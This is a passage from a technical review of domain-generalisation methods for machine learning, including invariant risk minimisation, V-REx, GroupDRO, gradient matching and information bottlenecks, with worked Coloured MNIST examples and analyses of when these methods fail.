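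Another remedy is to make the featuriser keep enough information to reconstruct its input. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues add a decoder that reconstructs the image from the features, and penalise its squared difference from the original. They reason that no one can know in advance which details will matter in an unseen domain, but features that can reproduce the image have lost none of them. They derive two lower bounds on the label information available in the unseen domain. One is high when the seen and unseen domains are well aligned, and the other when reconstruction is good, so reconstruction can be a fallback if alignment fails.

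Reconstruction and alignment conflict when the domains look different, because features that can rebuild both a photograph and a sketch also reveal which is which. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues state that both cannot be achieved perfectly, but they prove only that the smallest possible mismatch between domains never increases when the limit on reconstruction error is relaxed. This result allows for cases with no conflict, such as domains whose images already have the same distribution.

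In the experiments, reconstruction helped most where the original method was weakest. On a ten-class version of Coloured MNIST, it raised the accuracy of invariant risk minimisation from 61.5% to 71.0%, and that of the strongest method tested from 85.7% to 87.1%. The figures for these two methods without reconstruction came from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up may explain part of the gains. On the original two-class Coloured MNIST, no method gained more than half a percentage point and one lost 0.3 points. This is expected, because a decoder needs the colour as much as the digit to reconstruct the image, so reconstruction preserves spurious features as well as useful ones.

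A third approach gives the model two sets of features and aligns only one of them. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bui and colleagues that learns domain-specific features alongside features whose distribution P(Z) matches across domains. The domain-specific features can keep information that alignment would have removed. That information is hard to use in a new domain, because there are no labels to show which domain-specific patterns still apply.

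### When discarding is the purpose

Losing information is the goal when someone wants to remove a shortcut, although each of these remedies treats it as a problem. To work in the test domain, a model trained on Coloured MNIST has to stop using colour, and its training accuracy must then fall from 85% to 75%. A measure of label information in the training domains would therefore count the change as a loss.

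Vuong and colleagues allow a featuriser to retain more than the invariant information, because keeping colour in the features would be harmless if the classifier did not use it. But ordinary training does not penalise the classifier for using colour. The argument for removing colour from the features is that the classifier then cannot use it.

Whether removing colour improves accuracy depends on the new domain. The digit rule is right 75% of the time in every domain, so colour is the better rule wherever it matches the label more often than that. If the next domain resembles the training domains, with colour matching 85% of the time, removing it lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. If colour matches only 10% of the time, removing it raises accuracy by 65 points. The variation between 80% and 90% in training shows that colour's reliability can change, but not how far or in which direction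 it will change next.

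## How does invariant risk minimisation work?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a featuriser so that the same classifier on top of it is the best possible in every training domain. Unlike feature alignment, it allows features to be more common in some domains than in others. In the first hospital example, a shadow means the same chance of illness in both hospitals, so IRM accepts it as a feature, while alignment discourages it. IRM rejects colour in Coloured MNIST because the best prediction for a red image differs between the two training domains.

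### Origins in causal inference

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used stability across domains to find the direct causes of a variable. If an experimenter interferes with other variables but not with the target, the distribution of the target given all its direct causes stays the same. For each subset of the measured variables, their method tests whether a regression on that subset has the same coefficients and error distribution in every domain. It reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. In data from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one gene varied more in the knockout samples than in ordinary ones, so the empty subset failed. After they accounted for the activity of a second gene, they could no longer reject invariance.

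This search does not extend to images. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets and twenty have over a million, and a single pixel is not a meaningful cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learn the features instead of selecting them from a list. They also weaken the test, for a reason that a small example makes clear. Suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
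X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

There are two training domains, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best linear predictions of Y have these coefficients:

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 for X₁, 0.909 for X₂ | 0.048 for X₁, 0.952 for X₂ |

Only the regression on X₁ alone is the same in both domains. ERM puts most of its weight on X₂, which tracks Y more closely, so ERM's error can grow without limit in a domain where something else determines X₂. The errors of the regression on X₁ have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so a test that compares whole error distributions rejects it. Alignment also rejects X₁, because the variance of X₁ differs between domains. IRM accepts X₁ because it compares only the best predictors, and the best predictor from X₁ is the same in both domains.

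### From a two-level problem to a penalty

Let Φ be the featuriser, w the classifier and Rₑ the average loss in domain e. IRM solves

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: in every training domain e, no other classifier on Φ has a lower loss than w.

With squared loss or cross-entropy, the best classifier predicts the expected label for each feature value. The constraint therefore requires this expectation to be the same in every domain, wherever the domains share feature values. For a label with two classes, this is equivalent to P(Y|Z) being the same across domains at those values.

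The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own optimisation. Any change to the featuriser changes the best classifier in every domain, so an exact method would have to solve for all of them again at each training step. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty for how far w is from optimal in each domain.

The obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and the domain's own best classifier, works badly even in the small example. Suppose the features are X₁ and c·X₂ and the classifier is w = (1, 0), so the right answer is c = 0. As c shrinks, the domain's best classifier compensates with a larger weight on the second feature. With σ² = 10, that weight is 0.91 at c = 1 and 91 at c = 0.01. The penalty grows without limit as c approaches zero and is zero only at c = 0, so gradient descent moves away from the solution.

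Under least squares, a linear classifier is optimal exactly when E[ZZᵀ]w = E[ZY], so the squared difference between the two sides can serve as a smoother penalty. In the example, this penalty equals c²σ⁴, which is smallest at c = 0.

Training could still reduce the penalty almost to zero without making anything invariant, because halving the features and doubling the classifier leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Fixing the classifier w prevents this, and the model loses nothing because the featuriser can absorb any change in w. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that fixing w to the single number 1 is enough. A linear predictor can be split into features and a classifier that is optimal in every domain if and only if, in each domain, rescaling the predictor very slightly does not change the loss to first order.

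The result is IRMv1, the version that people use in practice. Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and training minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative measures whether making all predictions slightly more or less extreme would lower the loss in that domain. When a network relies on colour, more confident predictions would help in the domain where colour is 90% reliable, and less confident ones would help where it is 80% reliable. No single level of confidence minimises the loss in both domains, so some penalty remains.

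Squaring a derivative estimated from a small batch would overstate the penalty, because noise in the estimate makes its square larger on average. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore estimate the derivative on two separate batches and multiply the results. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which looks for robust directions in the features of language models, computes its IRM baseline the same way. It splits each domain's examples into even- and odd-numbered ones to get the two batches.

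### A worked example

Coloured MNIST is simple enough to work through by hand with squared loss. Code colour, digit class and label as +1 or −1. The correlation r between colour and label is then 0.6 in the first training domain and 0.8 in the second, while for digit class it is 0.5 in both. If the model predicts b times one feature, its loss in a domain, with the extra scale w, is

w²b² − 2wbr + 1.

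The derivative at w = 1 is 2b(b − r), so the penalty is 4b²(b − r)². *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) derives the same form for a more general model with one feature.

| Predictor | Loss, domain 1 | Loss, domain 2 | Total loss | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, b = 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.0392 |
| Digit class, b = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Nothing, b = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

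Without a penalty, using colour gives a total risk 0.48 lower than using the digit. The digit gives the lower objective once λ exceeds 0.48/0.0392, which is about 12. Readjusting b for colour as λ grows raises the threshold only slightly, to about 12.5.

A real network can mix the two features. If it predicts b₁ times colour plus b₂ times digit class, setting the penalty to zero in both domains gives two equations, and subtracting one from the other leaves b₁(b₂ − 1) = 0. Since b₂ = 1 would require b₁² = −0.5, which is impossible, b₁ must be zero. The only mixtures with zero penalty are therefore the digit rule with b₂ = 0.5 and the predictor that ignores the image. At any finite λ, the best mixture still uses a little colour, because a small amount lowers the loss while barely raising the penalty. Researchers have since found other data on which a spurious predictor also has zero penalty.

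The predictor that ignores the image incurs no penalty because it outputs zero, and rescaling zero changes nothing. It is worse than the digit rule only on the ordinary loss, and gradient descent may not get from it to the digit rule. For a model that uses digit class alone, the penalty rises and then falls between b = 0 and b = 0.5. Once λ exceeds 8, gradient descent that starts at b = 0 gets stuck nearby. The digit needs a λ of 12 to beat colour, so applying the full penalty from the start can stop the model from learning the digit rule. The IRM baseline in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* starts with a penalty weight of 1, which keeps early training closer to ERM, then switches to the chosen value and resets the optimiser.

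### What the linear theorem guarantees

A classifier that is optimal in two or three training domains may not be optimal in others, but Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it will be under certain conditions. The label must be a linear function of some stable variables plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of them. The input must be a linear mixture of the stable variables and other variables, which may be related to the noise in any way. A linear map must be able to recover the stable variables from this mixture.

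Suppose a linear featuriser keeps r independent directions of the input and allows one classifier to be optimal in every training domain. That classifier is then optimal in all domains that fit the model, provided that there are more than

d − r + d/r

training domains and that they differ enough. The formal requirement on variety is that for every nonzero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one for each domain, span more than d − r dimensions. Here X is the input and ε the noise in the label.

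In the proof, x is the difference between the learned predictor and the true one. Each domain's vector then describes the error that would show up in its data. The featuriser discards d − r directions, so it can hide only errors that lie within them. If the vectors span more than d − r dimensions, the error shows up in at least one domain.

A featuriser that keeps more information needs fewer training domains. With ten input dimensions, one that keeps five directions needs at least eight domains, and one that keeps a single direction needs at least twenty. Variety among the domains is just as important. Arjovsky and colleagues show that almost any set of input covariances meets the variety condition, but domains that are nearly alike would only barely meet it, and a finite sample might not reveal the differences between them. For this reason, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026),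 which applies IRM to text classification, gives its training domains spurious correlations of different strengths.

In simulations with three training domains and two sets of ten input variables, IRM estimated the true coefficients more accurately than either ERM or the subset search of Peters and colleagues in all eight set-ups. Some set-ups included hidden common causes or scrambled inputs. The theorem would usually require far more than three domains, and Arjovsky and colleagues call their bound pessimistic. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear featurisers, the case that matters for images.

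Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove a result that covers nonlinear features and concerns when a predictor based on an invariant feature has the lowest possible worst-case loss across all domains. A sufficient condition is that, for every domain, the possible domains also include a modified version in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label. For animal photographs, the modified version could show the same animal in the same light and wind in front of a green screen. If the possible domains include only animals in their natural habitats, the background is always informative and the condition fails. The theorem identifies which feature is worth finding, but doesn't guarantee that training on a few domains will find it.

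### The Coloured MNIST results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the two training domains of Coloured MNIST, ten times for each method.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Ideal invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM's training accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's, but its accuracy in the test domain was about 50 points higher, which is strong evidence that the penalty can remove a shortcut that ERM learns. However, the IRM network probably still made some use of colour, because its accuracy fell by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 points for the greyscale network. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that the relation between the IRM network's output and the label differed somewhat across domains,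 mostly for extreme outputs, where they suspect there were too few examples.

The result also depends on choosing good hyperparameters. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) reprints these scores beside those of its own method and notes that some results in the comparison came from tuning on the test set, which is impossible when the test domain is truly unseen.

### Methods that compare losses

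V-REx, the method proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalises differences between the domains' losses:

Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ).

A predictor that relies on a shortcut does better where the shortcut is more reliable, so equalising losses across domains discourages reliance on the shortcut. In the worked example, colour at b = 0.7 has losses of 0.65 and 0.37, a variance of 0.0196, while the digit has a loss of 0.75 in both domains. On Coloured MNIST, V-REx scored 68.7% in the test domain, close to IRM's 66.9%. It did better than IRM when the mix of digits, classes or shades of colour also differed between the training domains. V-REx is weaker when label noise differs between domains. If one hospital's diagnoses are less reliable than another's, even the right predictor has unequal losses, and V-REx can make predictions worse at the hospital with more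 reliable diagnoses. IRM tolerates this difference because the same predictor remains optimal at both hospitals.

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

minimise max over groups g of R_g.

Whether GroupDRO avoids the shortcut depends on how the developer defines the groups. If they are the two training domains of Coloured MNIST, the worst loss at b = 0.6 is 0.64 for colour and 0.75 for the digit, so GroupDRO keeps the colour shortcut. This matches the experiment, where accuracy was 88.9% in training and 22.3% in the test. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) instead make a group for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Coloured MNIST would have four such groups, including those with images whose colour points to the wrong label.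 A rule based on colour does badly on those images, so GroupDRO favours the digit, but someone must already know that colour is the shortcut.

GroupDRO also needs strong regularisation, because a large network can fit every training example and so reduce every group's training loss to nearly zero. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, ERM and GroupDRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights, GroupDRO's accuracy on that group rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8%.

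### Methods that compare gradients or classifiers

A loss gradient describes how each weight should change to fit the data better. If the gradients differ between domains, the network is learning different things from each domain. Three methods build on this idea. In the formulas, g_A and g_B are the average gradients in domains A and B.

Koyama and Yamaguchi's method, inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), penalises the variance of the average gradients across domains, which for two domains is proportional to

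‖g_A − g_B‖².

IGA pushes the network towards weights at which both domains produce the same update. Koyama and Yamaguchi tested it on an extended Coloured MNIST in which a blue channel reverses the relation between digit and label. Digit shape alone is then unreliable, but shape and blue together predict the label 75% of the time in every domain. Because blue is more common in some domains than others, features with the same distribution in every domain would have to leave it out. IGA reached 59.4% accuracy in the worst domain, compared with 43.0% for IRM and 17.6% for ERM. However, smaller batches made the variance of the gradients across domains too noisy, so IGA needed the full dataset at every step and Koyama and Yamaguchi could not use it on larger image collections.

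Fish, from Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, rewards gradients that point the same way:

average loss − γ · (g_A · g_B).

When the inner product is positive, a small step that improves the model in one domain also improves it in the other. Calculating the gradient of this term directly takes a lot of computation, so Fish approximates it. It copies the model, updates the copy on one batch from each domain in turn, and then moves the original model partway towards the copy. On a small dataset with one stable and several spurious features, ERM scored 97% in training and 57% in testing, while Fish scored 93% in both.

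Two domains can have the same average gradient even if individual examples disagree much more in one of them. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, therefore match the variances of the gradients from individual examples:

λ · average over domains of ‖vₑ − v̄‖²,

where vₑ lists the gradient variance of each weight in domain e and v̄ is the mean of these lists. Matching them makes the loss curve in similar ways around the final weights, so that a small change in the weights has similar effects in each domain. It also tends to equalise the losses. With squared loss, the gradient for the model's constant term is proportional to the prediction error, so when errors average zero its variance is proportional to the loss itself. To save time, developers often compute the variances only for the classifier's weights.

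Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, return to the original two-level problem and give each domain its own classifier. The model predicts with the average of these classifiers, and each domain's classifier w_A is trained to satisfy

w_A minimises R_A(½(w_A + w_B)∘Φ), and likewise for w_B.

Training updates the classifiers in turn until they reach an equilibrium, where none can lower its own domain's loss. Each classifier can move the average anywhere, so training can settle only if the average is optimal in every domain. Ahuja and colleagues prove that these equilibria match the invariant predictors exactly, including for many nonlinear classifiers. In the worked example, colour has no equilibrium because the loss-minimising average is 0.6 in one domain and 0.8 in the other. Each update undoes the last, and the two classifiers move further apart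 indefinitely.

### Training without domain labels

All these methods need to know which domain or group each example came from. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that clinical datasets often lack reliable or relevant records of this. Domains can be inferred by clustering, but *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) warns that the clusters may not match the real domains, and cites work showing that the real domains can't be recovered without outside information. *ProME* (2026) divides the training examples into low- and high-margin groups, roughly the harder and easier ones, and makes this division part of learning the features so that the groups don't become outdated. It then applies an IRM or V-REx penalty to these groups. It needs no group labels for training, although its validation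 data have them.

Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, uses the order in which someone collected the data instead. The method trains features that look as if they came from a single unchanging distribution, according to a detector that reads them in sequence. The detector measures how far each example lies from its nearest neighbour so far and ranks the newest distance among the others. Without a shift, these ranks are uniformly random. The detector bets against that assumption, and its capital Sₜ grows if the ranks show a pattern. Training minimises

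average loss + λ · average of Sₜ,

with smooth approximations to the minimum and the ranking so that gradients can pass through them.

This works even when the data change gradually and have no separate domains. In one experiment, the reliability of a spurious feature fell steadily from 100% to 70% during training and was 10% at test time. Majumdar's method came close to the 75% ceiling, while ERM did badly. On a version of Coloured MNIST, Majumdar's method performed about as well as IRM, which was given the exact boundary between the two domains. However, that version is easier than the original. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in the first half of the data and 60% in the second, so on average it is no more accurate than the digit, whereas in the original it is 10 points more accurate.

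Despite the similar name, deceptive risk minimisation is closer to alignment than to IRM. It makes P(Z), or P(Z|Y) in the version for Coloured MNIST, constant over time. If the scans from hospital A came before those from hospital B, it would discourage using the shadow, which IRM allows. Majumdar acknowledges that an invariant prediction rule may exist even where no features can hide the shift, and says his method is the wrong tool in such cases. The method can also miss shifts that never appear in training. A robot that has seen tables vary only in blue and green may learn to ignore those colours and still fail when the amount of red changes.

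## When does invariant risk minimisation fail to find the invariant features?

IRM fails when a spurious feature satisfies its constraint because the same classifier on that feature is optimal in every training domain. Even perfect optimisation doesn't prevent this. The risk is greatest when there are fewer training domains than ways for spurious features to vary. IRMv1 can also fail where IRM would not, because its penalty is easier to satisfy than IRM's original constraint.

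### Too few training domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a simple model of classification. The label y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. The invariant features z_c and the spurious features z_e then follow Gaussian distributions:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I)
z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I)

The values of μ_c and σ_c are the same in every domain, while μ_e and σ_e vary. The input is a function of all these features that loses no information about them. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each domain, so any failure comes from the objective rather than sampling noise.

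When the input is a linear function of the features and the featuriser is also linear, IRM's success depends on the number of training domains. If there are more domains than spurious dimensions, and the domains differ in enough directions, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features. If there are as many domains as spurious dimensions or fewer, its solution relies on spurious features. In that case, some predictor that uses only spurious features even has a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

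Suppose, for example, that photographs of cows and camels have two spurious features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky. The table gives the features' averages for cows. The averages for camels are the same with the sign reversed, and each feature has variance 1.

| | Greenness | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training domain 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
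| New domain | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each feature changes between the training domains, but their sum does not. If cows and camels are equally common, predicting from the sign of the sum is right 98.3% of the time in both training domains and 1.7% of the time in the new one. Suppose the animal's shape is an invariant feature with mean 1 for cows, −1 for camels and variance 1. Predicting from shape alone is right 84.1% of the time in every domain. IRM will use shape and the sum together, since both satisfy its invariance condition, and its predictions will be right 99.0% of the time in the training domains and 6.8% of the time in the new one.

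The threshold follows from counting equations. A weighted combination of the two features, with weights p = (p₁, p₂), has the same relation to the label in both training domains if

p·μ₁ = c σ₁²
p·μ₂ = c σ₂²

for some number c. For any c, these are two linear equations in two unknowns, so they have a solution whenever μ₁ and μ₂ point in different directions. A third domain adds a third equation, which the same weights would satisfy only by coincidence. If greenness and brightness both averaged 2 there, for instance, the sum would average 4, and IRM would reject it.

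Other invariance methods have the same weakness. The sum has the same distribution within each class in both training domains, so aligning P(Z|Y) would not remove it. Its loss is also the same in both domains, so V-REx would not penalise it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their results to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on differences in loss.

Complex data is expected to have far more spurious dimensions than training domains. PACS, for example, provides only three training domains at a time. However, the relevant count is the number of directions in which spurious features can change. If backgrounds only vary in two ways, a feature unaffected by either will keep its relation to the label in new domains, so relying on it does no harm. But it is hard to know in advance that a new domain won't vary in a third way.

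### Non-linear featurisers

The guarantee no longer holds for non-linear featurisers unless the training domains nearly cover every domain where the model might be used. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that is almost optimal on the penalised objective and nearly identical to the best invariant predictor on the training data. But in any domain where the spurious features have a sufficiently different mean than in training, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every input. If the spurious correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero.

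Such a predictor can exist because high-dimensional Gaussian data concentrate in a thin region around each mean. A featuriser can output only the invariant features for inputs in the regions that the training data occupy, and all the features for inputs elsewhere. Hardly any training examples fall outside those regions, so the switch has almost no effect on the loss or the penalty. In a distant new domain, nearly every input falls outside them, so the featuriser almost always outputs all the features.

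This proof shows that a bad solution exists, but it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find one. It does rule out any guarantee that rests only on a low training loss and a low penalty. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction needs training domains that barely overlap.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

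IRM compares the average label for each feature value across domains, but IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all predictions would lower a domain's loss. Kamath and colleagues show that a predictor can pass this weaker check while using colour.

Their example changes the numbers in Coloured MNIST. The digit class matches the label 90% of the time instead of 75%. Colour matches the label 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. The predictors are weighted sums of digit class and colour, coded as before, and the loss is half the squared error.

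| Predictor | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss, domain 1 | Loss, domain 2 | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty weight | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher loss in the test domain. (Kamath and colleagues give ERM's test loss as 0.28, but the predictor they report gives 0.30, which doesn't change the ranking.) Increasing the penalty weight makes the problem worse by gradually moving the solution from ERM's to the one in the third row.

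In the original Coloured MNIST, the only weighted sums with zero penalty were the digit rule and the predictor that ignores the image. Two more appear when the digit is reliable enough. If a is the correlation between digit class and label, their weights are

digit: 1/(2a)
colour: ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)).

The square root is real only if a is at least 0.707, which means the digit class matches the label at least 85.4% of the time. Here a is 0.8, so this condition is met.

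The next table shows how the IRMv1 solution avoids the penalty. It compares the prediction with the average label for images whose digit class is +1.

| | Colour agrees with digit | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1's prediction | 0.956 | 0.294 |
| Average label, domain 1 | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| Average label, domain 2 | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| Average label, test | 0 | 0.976 |

In every domain, the predictions are too high when colour agrees with the digit and too low when it disagrees. Scaling them all up would reduce one error and increase the other, and the two effects cancel exactly. IRM's original constraint would rule out these predictions, because images with the output 0.294 have an average label of 0.385 in one training domain and 0.5 in the other.

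Adding more domains of this kind doesn't help. The derivative in the penalty is a linear function of how often colour matches the label, so if it is zero at two different match rates, it is zero at all of them. IRMv1 will still select this predictor as long as colour matches the label in more than about 72% of the training images.

The practical harm in this example is smaller than the losses suggest. Every predictor except the one that ignores the image follows the digit when the two cues disagree, because the formulas above give the digit more weight than colour whenever a is below 1. These predictors are therefore all 90% accurate in every domain. The model's confidence does become less reliable, which would matter to a hospital that treats only patients above a certain predicted risk.

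Kamath and colleagues also trained real networks with 100 random choices of hyperparameters and training data. On the original Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the altered version, the two were about equal, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 should do worse. Its disadvantage became more visible when the network processed digit and colour in separate branches.

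The failure was clearest when the roles were also swapped, so that colour had the stable relation to the label and the digit's reliability varied. The swap doesn't change the mathematical problem. The results probably differ because a network can read colour without error but has to learn to recognise digits, so the swapped task is closer to the idealised one. The failure was generally harder to see with logistic loss than with squared loss.

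### Choosing between invariant features

Even exact IRM can choose badly when several features are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two features, x₁ and x₂, each taking the values −1, 0 and +1. In every domain, the average label is 0.3x₁ given x₁ alone and 0.3x₂ given x₂ alone. But the relation between the label and the two features together varies across domains, so no invariant predictor can use both.

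IRM picks whichever feature has the lower training loss. A feature gives no information about the label when it is 0. The feature x₁ is 0 a third of the time in every domain, while the frequency with which x₂ is 0 varies between domains. If x₂ is rarely 0 in the training domains, IRM picks x₂. In a domain where x₂ is nearly always 0, the resulting predictor's loss approaches 0.50, the same as ignoring the input, whereas a predictor using x₁ would have had a loss of 0.47 in every domain.

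A feature can also be invariant across every training domain but change in other domains. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous family of domains in which the digit's reliability stays at 90% throughout the training range and varies outside it. Even infinitely many training domains from that range would not reveal the change. Almost any two domains are enough for exact IRM to identify the predictors that are invariant everywhere if there are finitely many possible inputs and the probabilities vary smoothly enough that their behaviour in one part of the family determines their behaviour in the rest.

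### When the invariant features explain the label completely

Coloured MNIST is unusual because colour contains information about the label that the digit does not: it follows the noisy label, so it hints at whether someone flipped that label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call invariant features like the digit partially informative. Invariant features are fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input reveals nothing more about the label:

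Y ⊥ X | Φ(X).

Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labelled datasets are of this second type. An annotator who can see a cow labels the image "cow" whatever the background, and would use the background only if the animal were blurred.

Fully informative features may sound easier to learn, but they can leave the invariance constraint with nothing to detect. Suppose x₁ always equals the label, which is 0 or 1, and x₂ equals it 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another. A linear classifier predicts 1 if

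w₁(x₁ − ½) + w₂(x₂ − ½) > 0.

The classifier makes no mistakes in any training domain whenever w₁ is larger than |w₂|. If the loss is the error rate, no other classifier can do better, so all of these classifiers satisfy IRM's constraint, and adding domains doesn't narrow the choice. Their predictions can differ when x₂ takes a value that never occurred in training. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 gets a score of 0.25 and the wrong label.

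An information bottleneck breaks the tie by penalising information about the input, which is simply the entropy of the features when they are a fixed function of the input. In the domain where x₂ equals the label 90% of the time, and with equally common labels, the options are:

| Classifier uses | Training error | Information in the score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 0% | 1 bit |
| x₂ only | 10% | 1 bit |
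| Both, with w₁ > \|w₂\| > 0 | 0% | 1.47 bits |

The score takes two values if the classifier uses only x₁ and four if it uses both features. The bottleneck therefore selects the classifier that uses x₁ alone, which is the only one that makes no errors and has a score carrying 1 bit of information.

The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance constraint. In Coloured MNIST, colour and digit class carry 1 bit each and colour is more accurate in training, so ERM with a bottleneck would use colour. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the bottleneck with the constraint works for linear models, whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative. For classification, this requires that the invariant features take only values in new domains that they also took in training. Without this condition, no method can guarantee success. For example, if every tumour in the training data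 is either under 5 mm and harmless or over 10 mm and malignant, the data do not determine how to label a 7 mm tumour.

Favouring less information can also remove a useful invariant feature. Suppose an X-ray sign always matches the diagnosis, and a blood marker matches it 95% of the time in every hospital. Dropping the marker removes 0.29 bits of information without reducing training accuracy, so the bottleneck drops it. At a hospital whose X-rays are blurred, the marker would have been the best remaining evidence.

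### How much data IRM needs

Real datasets are finite, so the comparison with ERM also depends on how many examples each method needs. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, assume a bounded loss and a finite set H of candidate predictors that includes the right one. If the average label for a given input is the same in every domain, and every domain covers the same inputs, ERM comes within ν of the lowest possible loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

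(8L²/ν²) log(2|H|/δ)

examples, where L is the upper limit on the loss. When H is large, IRM needs the same number except that the 2 inside the logarithm becomes a 4. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, this is about 4% more, so neither method has a meaningful advantage.

When a spurious feature adds information about the label, ERM does not reach the right solution with any amount of data. For linear models with squared loss, IRM comes within a squared distance ε of the right coefficients after

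(16L′⁴/ε²) log(2|H|/δ)

examples, where L′ limits how fast the loss changes as the predictions are scaled. Halving the distance therefore takes sixteen times as many examples. The domains must also differ enough. If the label is a polynomial of degree p in the invariant features, the required number of domains grows like nᵖ, where n is the number of input dimensions. For a quadratic relation and 100 dimensions, that is on the order of 10,000 domains.

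This analysis excludes predictors close to zero, but IRMv1 can produce them. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling error by shifting the reliability of digit and colour in three domains by at most half a percentage point. After the shift, only the zero predictor, which ignores the image, satisfied IRMv1's constraint exactly. With a moderate penalty weight, IRMv1 gave much the same result as before the shift, but at a high weight its predictor abruptly collapsed to zero.

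Ahuja and colleagues tested their predictions on four versions of Coloured MNIST, using between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. IRM had a much lower test error than ERM on the original, on a version in which colour signals whether the label was flipped, and on a mixture of the two. But on the version where colour signals a flipped label, IRM's error was still 45%, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM.

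In the fourth version, the labels had no noise, and colour was correlated with the digit only because of which images the researchers selected. IRM and ERM performed about equally, as the theory predicts. All combinations of digit and colour occurred in training, so with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, both methods would learn to use the digit.

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 try to calculate how much data ERM needs across several domains, but errors in their proofs make the results unreliable. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes that each of E domains needs at least

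A/E + B

examples, where A and B depend on the desired accuracy and the complexity of the model. More domains would then reduce the number of examples needed from each, but never below B. The assumptions are a bounded loss, two classes and few ambiguous inputs, and each domain may have its own best classifier.

The theorem behind this formula cannot be right as stated. If half the domains give every input the opposite label from the other half, any single classifier is wrong half the time on average, however many examples there are. Separate classifiers fitted to each domain have a training loss no higher than one classifier fitted to all of them, but the proof assumes the reverse.

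Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, argues that strong regularisation can compensate for a lack of data in kernel models with a convex, bounded loss. The resulting bound includes a term for the difference between training and test domains, which more training data does not reduce. The rest of the bound relies on a step that rescales the error but not the constant that limits it, so the claimed rate does not follow.

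### Ways around these limits

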